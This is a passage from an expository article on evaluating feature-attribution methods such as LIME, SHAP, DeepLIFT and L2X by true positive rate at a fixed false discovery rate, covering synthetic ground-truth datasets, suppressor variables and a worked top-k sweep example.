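# Comparing feature-attribution methods by true positive rate at a fixed false discovery rate

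## Attribution scores, selected features and the two error rates

Feature-attribution methods are used to explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. The features might be a patient's age and blood pressure, or the words of a film review, and the output might be a probability. The many existing methods work in quite different ways and can rank different features highest for the same model and input.

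With real data, it is hard to tell which attribution method is right, because a large model is too complex for anyone to list the features that mattered. Researchers therefore build synthetic data and a model whose important features they know in advance, then run each method and count its correct and incorrect selections. One approach from statistics measures the share of important features that a method finds (its true positive rate, or power) while keeping the share of wrong features in its list (its false discovery rate) at or below some level, say 20%.

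The explained model, written $f$, is the model whose outputs a method has to explain. It need not describe the world correctly. If $f$ predicts a disease from a patient's postcode and does not use the gene that causes the disease, the postcode is an important feature and the gene is not.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, call an explanation local if it concerns one prediction and global if it concerns a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The correct features can differ between the two. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, built a dataset in which the first feature determines which others affect the output. For about half the inputs these are features 2 to 5, and for the rest they are features 6 to 9. All nine features matter over the whole dataset, but only five matter for any single input, so a method that lists all nine for one input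 makes four mistakes. The methods below all produce local scores.

### How the methods produce their scores

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of the input with some features removed from each and runs $f$ on every copy. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the input, and uses the coefficients as scores. In the original version, the linear model keeps only a fixed number of features, so all the others tie at zero.

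SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine revealing the input's feature values one at a time and noting how far the model's expected output moves when feature $i$ appears; the Shapley value is the average of that movement over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write it as

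$$\phi_i=\sum_{A\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|A|!\,(d-|A|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(A\cup\{i\})-v(A)\big],$$

where $F$ is the set of all $d$ features and $v(A)$ is the expected output when only the features in $A$ are known. The scores add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and the model's average output. The sum runs over a number of subsets that doubles with each added feature, so Kernel SHAP, the version for arbitrary models, estimates the scores with a weighted linear regression much like LIME's.

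Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive scores meet three conditions: the scores sum to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution grows. The proof takes $v$ as given, so it doesn't settle which method is best. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the choice of $v$ also has consequences. Choosing $v$ means deciding what values the unknown features take, and with correlated inputs different decisions give different scores.

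Gradient methods need access to the model's internals. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced saliency, which scores a feature by the absolute value of the output's derivative with respect to it. This measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the feature. Gradient times input, which some papers call Taylor, multiplies the signed derivative by the feature's value. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) proposed DeepLIFT, which compares the input with a reference input that the user picks. It passes the difference between the two outputs back through the network, layer by layer, to give each feature a share of it.

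L2X, Chen and colleagues' method, trains a second neural network to select $k$ features, where the user sets $k$ beforehand. Training maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between the selected features and the output of $f$, which pushes the network towards features that together carry as much information as possible about that output. For a new input, the trained network returns a weight for each feature, and L2X selects the $k$ features with the largest weights.

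These methods disagree even on tiny models. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a network with two inputs whose output rises with their sum until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat. When both inputs equal 1, a small change to either doesn't affect the output, so saliency and gradient times input score both at zero. Removing one input at a time would also suggest that neither matters, since the other keeps the output at its maximum. But DeepLIFT with a reference of zeros gives each input 0.5, and so does the Shapley value if an unknown input counts as zero.

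### From scores to a list

A researcher can count errors only after turning the scores into a list of selected features, because each selection is a claim that can be right or wrong. The list is usually made by sorting the scores and taking the top $k$. The order depends on how the researcher treats negative scores. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, used both one-sided and two-sided rankings. A one-sided ranking takes the largest signed scores, to find features that push the output up. A two-sided ranking takes the largest absolute scores, to find features that move the output in either direction.

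The model $f(x)=3x_1-2x_2$ ignores its third feature. Suppose its input is $(1, 4, 5)$ and the features are independent with mean zero. Saliency gives the scores 3, 2 and 0. Gradient times input gives 3, −8 and 0, as do SHAP and DeepLIFT with a reference of zeros.

| Ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
| Gradient times input, SHAP or DeepLIFT, two-sided | $x_2$ | $x_1$ | $x_3$ |
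| Gradient times input, SHAP or DeepLIFT, one-sided | $x_1$ | $x_3$ | $x_2$ |

In the last row, the ignored feature ranks above one that moved the output by 8. A one-sided ranking should be paired with a ground truth that counts only features that raise the output. If a benchmark pairs it with any other ground truth, it will record errors like this one, which come from the pairing rather than the scores. Saliency already discards the sign. L2X's weights don't indicate direction either, which is why Burns and colleagues included L2X only in their two-sided comparisons.

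### The two error rates

Let $I$ be the set of important features, meaning those that the benchmark's ground truth counts as correct finds, and let $L$ be the list of selected ones. All features outside $I$ are null features. An important feature on the list is a true positive and a null feature on the list is a false positive. An important feature that the list omits is a false negative. The true positive rate is the expected share of important features that the method selects:

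$$\text{TPR}=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{|L\cap I|}{|I|}\right].$$

The false discovery proportion describes a single list, and the false discovery rate is its expected value:

$$\text{FDP}=\frac{|L\setminus I|}{|L|},\qquad \text{FDR}=\mathbb{E}[\text{FDP}].$$

If a method selects no features, the false discovery proportion is 0/0. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995), which defined the FDR, sets the proportion to 0 in that case because selecting nothing produces no false discoveries. The true positive rate is also undefined when an input has no important features, so a benchmark that can include such inputs needs a stated rule for them.

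Suppose that 8 of 100 features are important and a method selects 10, of which 6 are important. The method has found 6 of the 8 important features, or 0.75, and its false discovery proportion is 4/10, or 0.4. Researchers estimate the true positive rate and the false discovery rate (FDR) by averaging these proportions over many inputs and repeated runs. Because the FDR is an average, a method with an FDR of 0.2 may still produce a list in which half the features are unimportant.

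A second way to average is to pool all the lists and divide the total number of false positives by the total number of selections. *A comparative review of estimates of the proportion unchanged genes* describes estimates of this form in genetics. The two averages can differ greatly. If a method selects one null feature for the first input and nine important features for the second, the false discovery proportions are 1 and 0 and their average is 0.5, while the pooled figure is 0.1. The two agree when every list has the same length $k$, so the distinction matters mostly for methods that determine the length of their own lists.

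### Why the false discovery rate

The more familiar measure of false alarms is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of null features that end up on the list. In the example above it is 4/92, or about 0.04, even though 40% of the list is wrong. The FPR divides the number of null features on the list by the total number of null features, while the false discovery proportion divides it by the length of the list. The second is more useful to someone reading an explanation, because the list is what they have. Burns and colleagues describe an oncologist who receives a treatment recommendation along with the genes that supposedly explain it. Null genes on that list could persuade the oncologist that the model is misreading the patient, or that it has picked up cancer-driving genes that it in fact ignored. Correctly leaving out thousands of other genes lowers the FPR but doesn't prevent these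 mistakes.

What links the two measures is the base rate $\pi$, the share of all features that are important. A randomly chosen feature is null and selected with probability $(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}$, and important and selected with probability $\pi\cdot\text{TPR}$. Dividing the first by the sum of both gives the pooled FDR:

$$\text{FDR}\approx\frac{(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}{(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}+\pi\,\text{TPR}}.$$

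This is Bayes' rule for the probability that a selected feature is null. *The Positive False Discovery Rate* (Storey, 2003) formally justified this Bayesian interpretation for a variant of the FDR that averages only over non-empty lists. The formula uses $\approx$ because it pools selected features across lists, while the FDR averages the proportion of null features in each list.

Suppose a method has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05, and the base rate is 0.076, about that of one of the synthetic models in the 2020 benchmark. The numerator of the FDR is $0.924\times0.05=0.0462$, and the important features add $0.076\times0.80=0.0608$ to the denominator. The FDR is therefore $0.0462/0.1070$, or about 0.43. More than two-fifths of the selected features are null, even though the method selects only one null feature in twenty. To bring the FDR down to 0.2 at the same TPR, the method would have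 to cut its FPR to about 0.016.

The base rate does most of the work here, as the same method shows at other values of $\pi$:

| Base rate $\pi$ | FDR at TPR 0.80 and FPR 0.05 | FDR of random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| 0.076 | 0.43 | 0.924 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

The last column follows from the formula. Someone who selects features at random picks important and null ones at the same rate, so TPR equals FPR, both cancel, and $1-\pi$ remains. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) state in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that a random classifier's precision equals the share of positives in the data. This is the same baseline, because precision is the share of a list that is correct, or one minus its false discovery proportion. Judging an FDR therefore requires knowing the base rate: an FDR of 0.43 is far better than chance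 when $\pi$ is 0.076 but barely better when $\pi$ is 0.5. A random ranking also has no power at an FDR of 0.2 unless at least 80% of the features are important, so this fixed level is demanding in most benchmarks.

Saito and Rehmsmeier use two sets of 20 cases to illustrate that the other measures do not reflect class imbalance. In both sets, a classifier has a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4. Its precision falls from 0.6 with 10 positives and 10 negatives to 0.33 with 5 positives and 15 negatives, while its accuracy stays at 0.6.

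Fixing the FDR rather than the FPR affects how readers interpret the results more than what information the results contain. Within one benchmark, every method faces the same base rate, so each pair of TPR and FPR corresponds to one value of the pooled FDR, and a plot of either kind can be converted into the other. An FPR of 0.05 sounds strict, but when few features are important, the selected lists may contain too many false positives to be useful.

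The familywise error rate, a stricter criterion than the false discovery rate, is the probability of making even one false discovery. Controlling it was the standard aim in statistics before 1995. Benjamini and Hochberg objected that this is often stricter than necessary. In a screen of chemicals for possible drugs, a few false leads are tolerable as long as they do not take up too much of the follow-up work. Similarly, one mistake in a list of 50 features counts as a familywise error, although the false discovery proportion is only 0.02.

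### Where the design comes from

The practice of comparing methods by power at a common error level developed in multiple testing, the branch of statistics that deals with many hypotheses at once. Benjamini and Hochberg used an early form of it. They simulated families of 4 to 64 hypotheses, fixed in advance which effects were real, and repeated each simulation 20,000 times. They then compared the average share of real effects that three procedures detected when all of them ran at level 0.05. Later comparisons of feature-attribution methods use mostly the same design, with the hypothesis "this feature did not matter" in place of "this effect is zero".

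Geneticists adopted the FDR quickly because a single study may test thousands of genes, some of which should show a real effect. Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, argued for using it in this field. Later studies tested FDR methods on simulated data, where the real effects were known. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2005), in *Power and type I error rate of false discovery rate approaches*, used 100 simulated datasets of genetic markers and found that an FDR method had only slightly more power than the classical Bonferroni correction. Tabangin, Woo and colleagues (2007), in *Comparison of false-discovery rate for genome-wide and fine mapping regions*, got good results from FDR methods across a whole simulated genome. But in fine mapping, which tests markers packed closely together, every method they tried did poorly and flagged a high proportion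 of the markers. Neighbouring markers tend to be inherited together, so their values are correlated, and correlation also causes problems for attribution methods.

Researchers tested explanation methods on synthetic data with known important features before they used the FDR to evaluate them. Chen and colleagues compared L2X with LIME, SHAP, saliency, DeepLIFT and gradient times input on four synthetic datasets, three of which they adapted from research on feature selection. They scored each method by the median rank it gave to the truly important features. This median can stay the same even when a method ranks an important feature below many null ones. If four features matter, ranks of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a median of 2.5, and so do ranks of 1, 2, 3 and 10. In the second case, a list long enough to include all four important features also includes six null features.

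Burns, Thomason and Tansey posted their paper in 2019 and published it in 2020. They kept the idea of using a model whose important features are known and compared the same six methods, but replaced the median rank with the true positive rate at each level of the false discovery rate (FDR). They wanted that scale because they were also proposing two statistical tests that set a cut-off for a target FDR, and needed to compare them with methods that only rank features.

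## Building a model whose important features are known

The true positive rate and the FDR both depend on which features count as important, so a benchmark must define them first. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes between the features that generated the label and the features that influence the model's prediction, even if the model has learned the wrong relationship. The second definition fits the purpose of feature attribution, which is to explain $f$ rather than how the labels were generated. The first is easier to apply because the researcher wrote the formula for the labels, so many benchmarks take the important features from that formula, train a model on the data and assume that the model relies on the same features.

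That assumption fails when the model has learned badly. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on just two images. Each showed one object in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, and both objects differed between the two classes. The network classified both images correctly, and it was still right every time when shown only the edge objects. When shown only the central objects, it did no better than guessing, so it had ignored the centre. An attribution method that correctly gave the central objects a score of zero would lose true positives under the first definition and none under the second.

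Two training images are an extreme case, but the problem also appears at ordinary sample sizes. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) used SHAP to explain tree-based models trained on Syn1, a dataset with two important features. SHAP's true positive rate was 64% with 10,000 training samples and 98% in a single run with a million. The attribution method was the same both times, so the lower rate was probably due largely to what the model hadn't learned from the smaller dataset.

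### Ways to obtain the ground truth

The most direct approach is to write $f$ as a formula and explain the formula itself. Features that do not appear in it are null, and there is no training error. But methods such as DeepLIFT need the layers of a network. The formula also shows which features $f$ can use, but not which ones mattered for a particular input. If $f(x)=x_1x_2$ and $x_1=0$, the output is zero whatever the value of $x_2$. A benchmark of local explanations needs a rule for deciding which features count as important for such inputs.

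Researchers who want to include every kind of method often train a network to reproduce the formula until its error is close to zero. This assumes that a network with the right outputs uses the right features. The assumption is reasonable when the inputs are independent and the test data cover the whole range of values, since two functions that agree almost everywhere must respond to the same features. Strongly correlated inputs make it unreasonable. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, a network that uses only $x_1$ and one that uses only $x_2$ can both have zero error. Zhang and colleagues connect this to what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, the existence of many equally accurate models that use different information.

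The model's error also has to be measured by comparing its predicted probabilities with the true ones, rather than by its accuracy on the labels. Syn1 draws each label at random from a probability that depends on the inputs, so even a model that had learned these probabilities exactly would predict only about 63% of the labels correctly. However good the fit, a trained network almost always keeps some small weights on the null features. Its output then depends slightly on all of them, and the benchmark has to treat these small effects as zero.

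#### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues avoid training altogether by choosing the weights themselves. Their main network identifies which of several colours covers the most pixels in an image. It is made of ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For whole numbers $x$, the expression

$$I_{>i}(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i)-\text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

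is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 if it is not. Subtracting $I_{>N}$ from $I_{>N-1}$ gives a unit $I_N$ that responds only to the number $N$. A pixel's colour consists of three whole numbers for red, green and blue, so the network can detect the colour $(R,G,B)$ with

$$C(r,g,b)=\text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\big),$$

which is 1 only if all three numbers match. Later layers add up the detections for each colour, and a final step converts the totals into probabilities. Each pixel of the target colour raises the target's probability, each pixel of a competing colour lowers it, and background pixels have no effect. The important pixels are therefore known exactly, along with the direction of their influence. One version of the network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many parameters as a small standard image classifier.

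A hand-set network is best suited to finding faults in attribution methods. If a method fails on it, the method cannot be accurate for every network of that type, but passing is little evidence that the method is accurate on other networks. Zhang and colleagues found a fault in integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Integrated gradients failed their test when the reference was black, a common default, and passed when the reference was the image's true background colour. They acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one.

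*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides a collection of small networks with hand-set weights, each of which isolates one kind of behaviour. In one, some features add the same amount to the score of every class. The final step depends only on the differences between the scores, so these features cancel out and are null, although the network computes with them. DeepLIFT gave them large attributions. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a widely used software library, which applied one of DeepLIFT's normalisation steps in the wrong place. Correcting this reduced the error to zero.

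Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. On a task where one feature changes the weight of another, DeepLIFT's mean squared error was zero for the hand-set network and 0.089 for the trained ones. They expected such a gap, because an imperfectly trained model may not follow the stated ground truth. But on a task where one feature can cancel another, DeepLIFT did worse on the hand-set network, with an error of 0.175 against 0.061. They suggest that cancellation in the hand-set network makes all the relevant gradients zero, while a trained network spreads the behaviour over many units. So a hand-set network removes doubt about which features are important, but it can make a method look worse than it would on the networks people use in practice.

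In most of these tasks, Lee and colleagues calculated the correct scores by setting inputs to a baseline value, usually zero. Although they knew every weight, they still had to choose this value, and the same choice makes SHAP scores differ.

#### Intervening on the input

A researcher can also leave the model as it is and find out what it uses by changing the input. If $x\setminus S_j$ is the input with part $S_j$ removed, the importance of that part is

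$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j).$$

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth used this approach in FunnyBirds (2023), a dataset of computer-generated birds whose class depends on parts such as the beak, wings and tail. As Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe it, removing a part reveals the background behind it. The training data also include birds with missing parts, so an image with a part removed is not entirely unfamiliar to the model. An unfamiliar input can change the output for reasons unrelated to the missing part.

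Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the idea to black-and-white images, time series and tables. Their ground truth does not require an accurate model. The time-series classifier had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 0.63, but they could still record how its output changed when they removed a part of the bird.

This approach's weakness is that its ground truth is itself a kind of attribution score. For the network described earlier, whose output stops rising once its two inputs sum to 1, the formula gives both inputs an importance of zero at $(1,1)$. A benchmark that used $g_j$ would therefore count the Shapley value as wrong on both features.

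The size of the intervention matters too. For tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues let each feature take values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and their intervention lowers a feature by one step. The output then changes by very nearly the derivative times 0.01, so the plain gradient should match the ground truth closely. It did, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1, while DeepLIFT scored 0.64, Kernel SHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56. A larger intervention could have favoured a different method.

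Interventions also produce a number for each feature, but calculating the true positive rate and FDR requires classifying each feature as important or unimportant. Since a trained network's output rarely stays unchanged after an intervention, the researcher must decide how large a change makes a feature important, and that decision affects both rates.

#### Putting synthetic labels on real inputs

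Generated inputs seldom have the complicated correlations of real data, so Ellinson and colleagues kept real inputs and replaced only the labels. Their first experiment used records of 30,000 credit-card holders. The first ten features were monthly bills and payments, which are closely correlated, and the eleventh was age. They generated the labels with the formulas of the Syn datasets. In a second experiment, on Californian housing, a district's longitude determined which of three formulas produced its label.

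In these experiments, the important features are those that generated the label. Using real inputs makes the test more realistic, but it is less certain than with independent inputs that a model trained on the data uses those same features, because the model can use one month's bill in place of the next month's.

### The Syn1 to Syn6 datasets

Six synthetic datasets recur in this literature. They grew out of the four that Chen and colleagues created for L2X. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar used the six-dataset version in 2018 to test INVASE, which trains one network to select features and another to predict the label from them. Each input has eleven independent features drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the label is 1 with probability

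$$P(Y=1\mid X)=\frac{1}{1+e^{U}}.$$

The datasets differ only in $U$. These are the versions that Ellinson and colleagues used:

| Dataset | $U$ | Important features | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | $X_1X_2$ | $X_1,X_2$ | 2/11 |
| Syn2 | $X_3^2+X_4^2+X_5^2+X_6^2-4$ | $X_3$ to $X_6$ | 4/11 |
| Syn3 | $-10\sin(0.2X_7)+\lvert X_8\rvert+X_9+e^{-X_{10}}-2.4$ | $X_7$ to $X_{10}$ | 4/11 |
| Syn4, $X_{11}<0$ | as Syn1 | $X_1,X_2,X_{11}$ | 3/11 |
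| Syn4, $X_{11}\ge0$ | as Syn2 | $X_3$ to $X_6$, $X_{11}$ | 5/11 |
| Syn5, $X_{11}<0$ | as Syn1 | $X_1,X_2,X_{11}$ | 3/11 |
| Syn5, $X_{11}\ge0$ | as Syn3 | $X_7$ to $X_{10}$, $X_{11}$ | 5/11 |
| Syn6, $X_{11}<0$ | as Syn2 | $X_3$ to $X_6$, $X_{11}$ | 5/11 |
| Syn6, $X_{11}\ge0$ | as Syn3 | $X_7$ to $X_{10}$, $X_{11}$ | 5/11 |

In Syn1 to Syn3, the important features are the same for every input. In Syn4 to Syn6, they depend on the sign of $X_{11}$, the switch feature, which is itself important for every input. About half the inputs in Syn4 and Syn5 have three important features, and the rest have five.

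This is a problem for any method that returns a fixed number of features. Ellinson and colleagues took the top five features for Syn4 and Syn5. When only three features are important, even a perfect ranking includes two null features in its top five, so the false discovery proportion is 0.4. Averaged over all inputs, a perfect ranking has an FDR of 0.2. They note that this choice can overstate the FDR and also give results for shorter lists.

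The switch feature is especially hard for gradient methods to detect. Changing $X_{11}$ from 2 to 1.9 does not affect the formula's output, which responds only when $X_{11}$ crosses zero. The derivative with respect to $X_{11}$ is therefore zero at almost every input, so saliency applied to the formula would never find this feature, even though the ground truth always counts it as important. A trained network usually turns the jump into a steep slope, so saliency may find $X_{11}$ when its value is near zero and miss it elsewhere.

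Researchers who reproduce these datasets need to check the code as well as the papers. Ellinson and colleagues found that the published formula for Syn3 differs from the code behind it, for both INVASE and L2X:

| Source | Published formula | Formula in the code |
|---|---|---|
| INVASE | $-10\sin(2X_7)+2\lvert X_8\rvert+X_9+e^{-X_{10}}$ | $-10\sin(0.2X_7)+\lvert X_8\rvert+X_9+e^{-X_{10}}-2.4$ |
| L2X | $-100\sin(2X_1)+2\lvert X_2\rvert+X_3+e^{-X_4}$ | $-100\sin(0.2X_1)+\lvert X_2\rvert+X_3+e^{-X_4}-2.4$ |

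The same four features are important in both versions, but they are easier to find in one than in the other. Over the usual range of a standard normal variable, $\sin(2X_7)$ rises and falls several times, while $\sin(0.2X_7)$ is almost a straight line, which a linear method such as LIME can follow. Subtracting 2.4, which is about the average of $|X_8|+e^{-X_{10}}$, centres $U$ near zero and keeps the two classes roughly balanced.

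The factor of 100 in L2X has a larger effect. In the code version, the sine term has a standard deviation of about 20, compared with about 0.6, 1.0 and 2.2 for the other three terms, so the first feature alone determines nearly every label. All four features still count as important in the ground truth, so a method can lose true positives by giving low ranks to the three that hardly affect the output. In the INVASE code, the sine term's standard deviation is about 2, so the four features have much more similar effects.

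Chen and colleagues describe their dataset with a switch feature inconsistently. They first say that features 2 to 5 generate the label when the first feature comes from a distribution centred at 3, but later list those features as important when the centre is −3. A benchmark that took its labels from one description and its ground truth from the other would list the wrong features as important for every input.

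### Using a feature and having an unusual value

In the datasets above, a feature is important if the formula for that input uses it. The statistical tests that Burns, Thomason and Tansey proposed instead compare the model's output with the outputs it would give if the feature's value were redrawn from a replacement distribution $Q$, which describes the values the feature could plausibly take given the other features. Under these tests, the feature is important if the actual output is unusual among the outputs from redrawn values.

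The two criteria can classify the same feature differently. Take $f(x)=3x_1-2x_2$ again, and let $Q$ be a standard normal distribution for $x_1$. If $x_1=3$, only about 0.3% of redrawn values would be as far from zero, so the output is unusual, which justifies selecting $x_1$. If $x_1=0.1$, about 92% would be at least as far from zero, so there is nothing unusual to detect. The model uses $x_1$ with the same coefficient in both cases. A benchmark that counts $x_1$ as important for both inputs will record a missed feature for the second, even though not selecting $x_1$ is correct under the test's criterion.

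The two criteria disagree even more about the switch feature in Syn4 to Syn6. Half of all redrawn values of $X_{11}$ have the same sign as the original and leave the output unchanged. The actual output is therefore never unusual, and a test based on $Q$ provides no basis for selecting $X_{11}$ for any input. One way to make the comparison fair is to generate inputs whose important features have unusual values under $Q$, so that both criteria identify the same features.

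A more familiar null hypothesis in statistics is conditional independence, which for feature $j$ would be

$$f(X)\perp X_j\mid X_{-j},$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for all the other features. It says that once the other features are known, $X_j$ provides no further information about the output. This works well for a real-world outcome such as a disease, since many recorded features may have no bearing on it once the others are known. But the output of $f$ is completely determined by its inputs. With the other features fixed, $X_j$ is the only thing left that can change the output, and knowing $X_j$ reveals the output exactly. The hypothesis can hold only if changing $X_j$ has no effect at all.

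Almost every feature in a trained network has some tiny effect, so the hypothesis of conditional independence is false for almost all of them. If there are no null features, there can be no false discoveries, and even a random list has an FDR of zero. Conditional independence also describes the whole distribution of inputs, so it doesn't show whether a feature mattered for a particular input. Comparing one output with redraws from $Q$ avoids both problems, because a feature with a real effect can still have an unremarkable value.

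### Suppressor variables

Correlated inputs can separate the two definitions of ground truth even when the model has learned perfectly. Suppose that a model has to predict $z$ from two inputs,

$$x_1=z+d,\qquad x_2=d,$$

where $d$ is noise that is independent of $z$. The model $f=x_1-x_2$ gives exactly $z$. It needs $x_2$ to remove the noise from $x_1$, yet $x_2$ on its own is unrelated to $z$. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable.

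Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, argue that a suppressor should not count as important. They count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target or if the researcher built such an association into the data. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a medical reason for this view. A model might predict epilepsy from activity in one brain region and use a sensor over a healthy region to subtract background noise. If an explanation highlights both regions, a doctor may conclude that both are involved in the disease.

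Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do not discuss suppressors, but $x_2$ is important under the definition they adopt. Raising $x_2$ by 1 changes the output exactly as much as raising $x_1$ by 1, so an explanation that left out $x_2$ would give a false account of how the model works. If the sensor that records $x_2$ broke, the predictions would be wrong, and someone checking the model would want to know that it relied on that sensor.

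Whether $x_2$ is unrelated to $z$ also depends on what else is known, because $x_2$ determines $z$ completely once $x_1$ is known. A benchmark also cannot require each important feature to be associated with the target on its own, because that rule would leave Syn1 with no important features. Each of Syn1's two features is independent of the label, as Chen and colleagues note of their original version, and only the combination of the two matters. Clark and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by also accepting associations that the researcher built in, but what counts as important then depends partly on the researcher's intention.

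For a benchmark that measures how well a method explains $f$, there is a stronger case for counting $x_2$ as important than for leaving it out. The other definition suits people who use the model to learn about the disease. They can reasonably object that a method that highlights suppressors misleads them about the disease, even though it describes the model accurately.

#### Experiments with suppressors

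Clark and colleagues tested sixteen attribution methods on 64-by-64-pixel images containing T- and L-shaped blocks. The shapes determined the class, and the pixels they covered were the ground truth. The background noise was independent between pixels in some images and smoothed in others. Smoothing correlated neighbouring pixels, which let a model use background pixels to estimate and remove the noise covering a shape. Popular methods often did no significantly better than random scores or simple edge detectors, neither of which uses the model. The popular methods gave importance to background pixels that had no statistical relationship with the class, and their explanations could differ greatly between types of network.

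These results show that the methods are unreliable for locating the shapes. They are weaker evidence that the methods misdescribe the models, because a network that used the background to remove noise did depend on background pixels. Clark and colleagues recognise that a network may need only some of the pixels in a shape, so one of their measures ignores missed pixels and reports only the share of total importance that falls on the shapes. This measure is similar to one minus the false discovery proportion, with each pixel weighted by its score. But it still counts every background pixel as an error, including any the network used.

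Gjølbye and colleagues proposed PatternLocal, a method for removing suppressors from explanations. It starts with a local linear approximation to the model, such as LIME's, then uses real data near the input to measure how strongly each feature varies together with the approximation's output. In the example above, that output is $z$. Its covariance with $x_1$ equals the variance of $z$, and its covariance with $x_2$ is zero, so the suppressor drops out of the explanation.

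They also worked through a non-linear case with three inputs,

$$x_1=s_1+d,\qquad x_2=s_2-d,\qquad x_3=d,$$

where the class is the sign of $s_1s_2$. A model can recover the class from $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$, whose derivatives with respect to the three inputs are $s_2$, $s_1$ and $s_1-s_2$. The derivative for the suppressor $x_3$ is zero only when $s_1=s_2$, and on average it is larger in size than either of the others. LIME, Kernel SHAP and the gradient all gave $x_3$ substantial importance in a simulation, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

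The proof that PatternLocal gives $x_3$ a score of exactly zero assumes that the features have the same covariances near the input as in the whole dataset. This holds when the neighbourhood is wide. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the features become almost uncorrelated, and PatternLocal's scores are again proportional to the original linear coefficients, including the suppressor's. The result therefore depends on the width of the neighbourhood and on having enough data close to the input.

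On the block images, PatternLocal did better than the other attribution methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes or when the shapes moved and rotated. But with moving shapes on a correlated background, it was no better than the edge detectors and sometimes worse. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute this to the shapes' sharp outlines. The edge detectors failed in their examples of brain scans, where the lesions were less distinct. The researchers tuned each method's settings by comparing its explanations with the ground truth on separate validation images. Real data has no ground truth to tune against, so all the methods might do worse in practice.

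When the inputs are independent, suppressors of this kind cannot occur, because no feature contains information about the noise in another.

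## Sweeping the number of selected features and reading power at a fixed FDR

Most attribution methods return a ranking and leave the user to decide how many features to select. Comparing them at a single list length could favour one method by accident, so researchers can try every length instead. Burns and colleagues did this for the six existing methods in their comparison. The procedure, a top-k sweep, goes as follows:

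1. Run the attribution method on one input and record a score for every feature.
2. Rank the features from highest to lowest, by signed score for a one-sided ranking or by absolute score for a two-sided one.
3. Select the top $k$ features, starting with $k=1$.
4. Compare the list with the ground truth. Record the share of important features that it contains and its false discovery proportion (FDP).
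5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every $k$ up to the total number of features.
6. Do the same for many inputs and several independent runs, then average both proportions at each $k$. The averages estimate the true positive rate (TPR) and the FDR.
7. Plot the TPR against the FDR, with one point for each $k$. This is the FDR-power curve.
8. Choose an FDR limit, such as 0.2, and take the highest TPR among the points at or below it. This is the method's power at that FDR. If no point qualifies, the power is 0, because only an empty list meets the limit.

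Burns and colleagues averaged over 10 runs with 100 inputs each. For L2X, $k$ must be set before training, so a strict sweep trains a new network for every $k$, and the list for $k=4$ may leave out a feature that the list for $k=3$ included. *iCOBRA User Guide* (Soneson, 2017) describes a package that does the counting and draws the curve from a table of scores and a table of true answers. It is typically used in genetics to compare methods for finding genes whose activity differs between groups.

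### A worked example with ten features

Suppose 3 of an input's 10 features are important. Method A ranks two important features first, then a null feature, then the remaining important one. Method B ranks a null feature first, then the three important ones. Both rank the other six null features last.

| $k$ | A adds | A's TPR | A's FDP | B adds | B's TPR | B's FDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
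| 1 | important | 0.33 | 0.00 | null | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | important | 0.67 | 0.00 | important | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | null | 0.67 | 0.33 | important | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | important | 1.00 | 0.25 | important | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 5 | null | 1.00 | 0.40 | null | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 10 | null | 1.00 | 0.70 | null | 1.00 | 0.70 |

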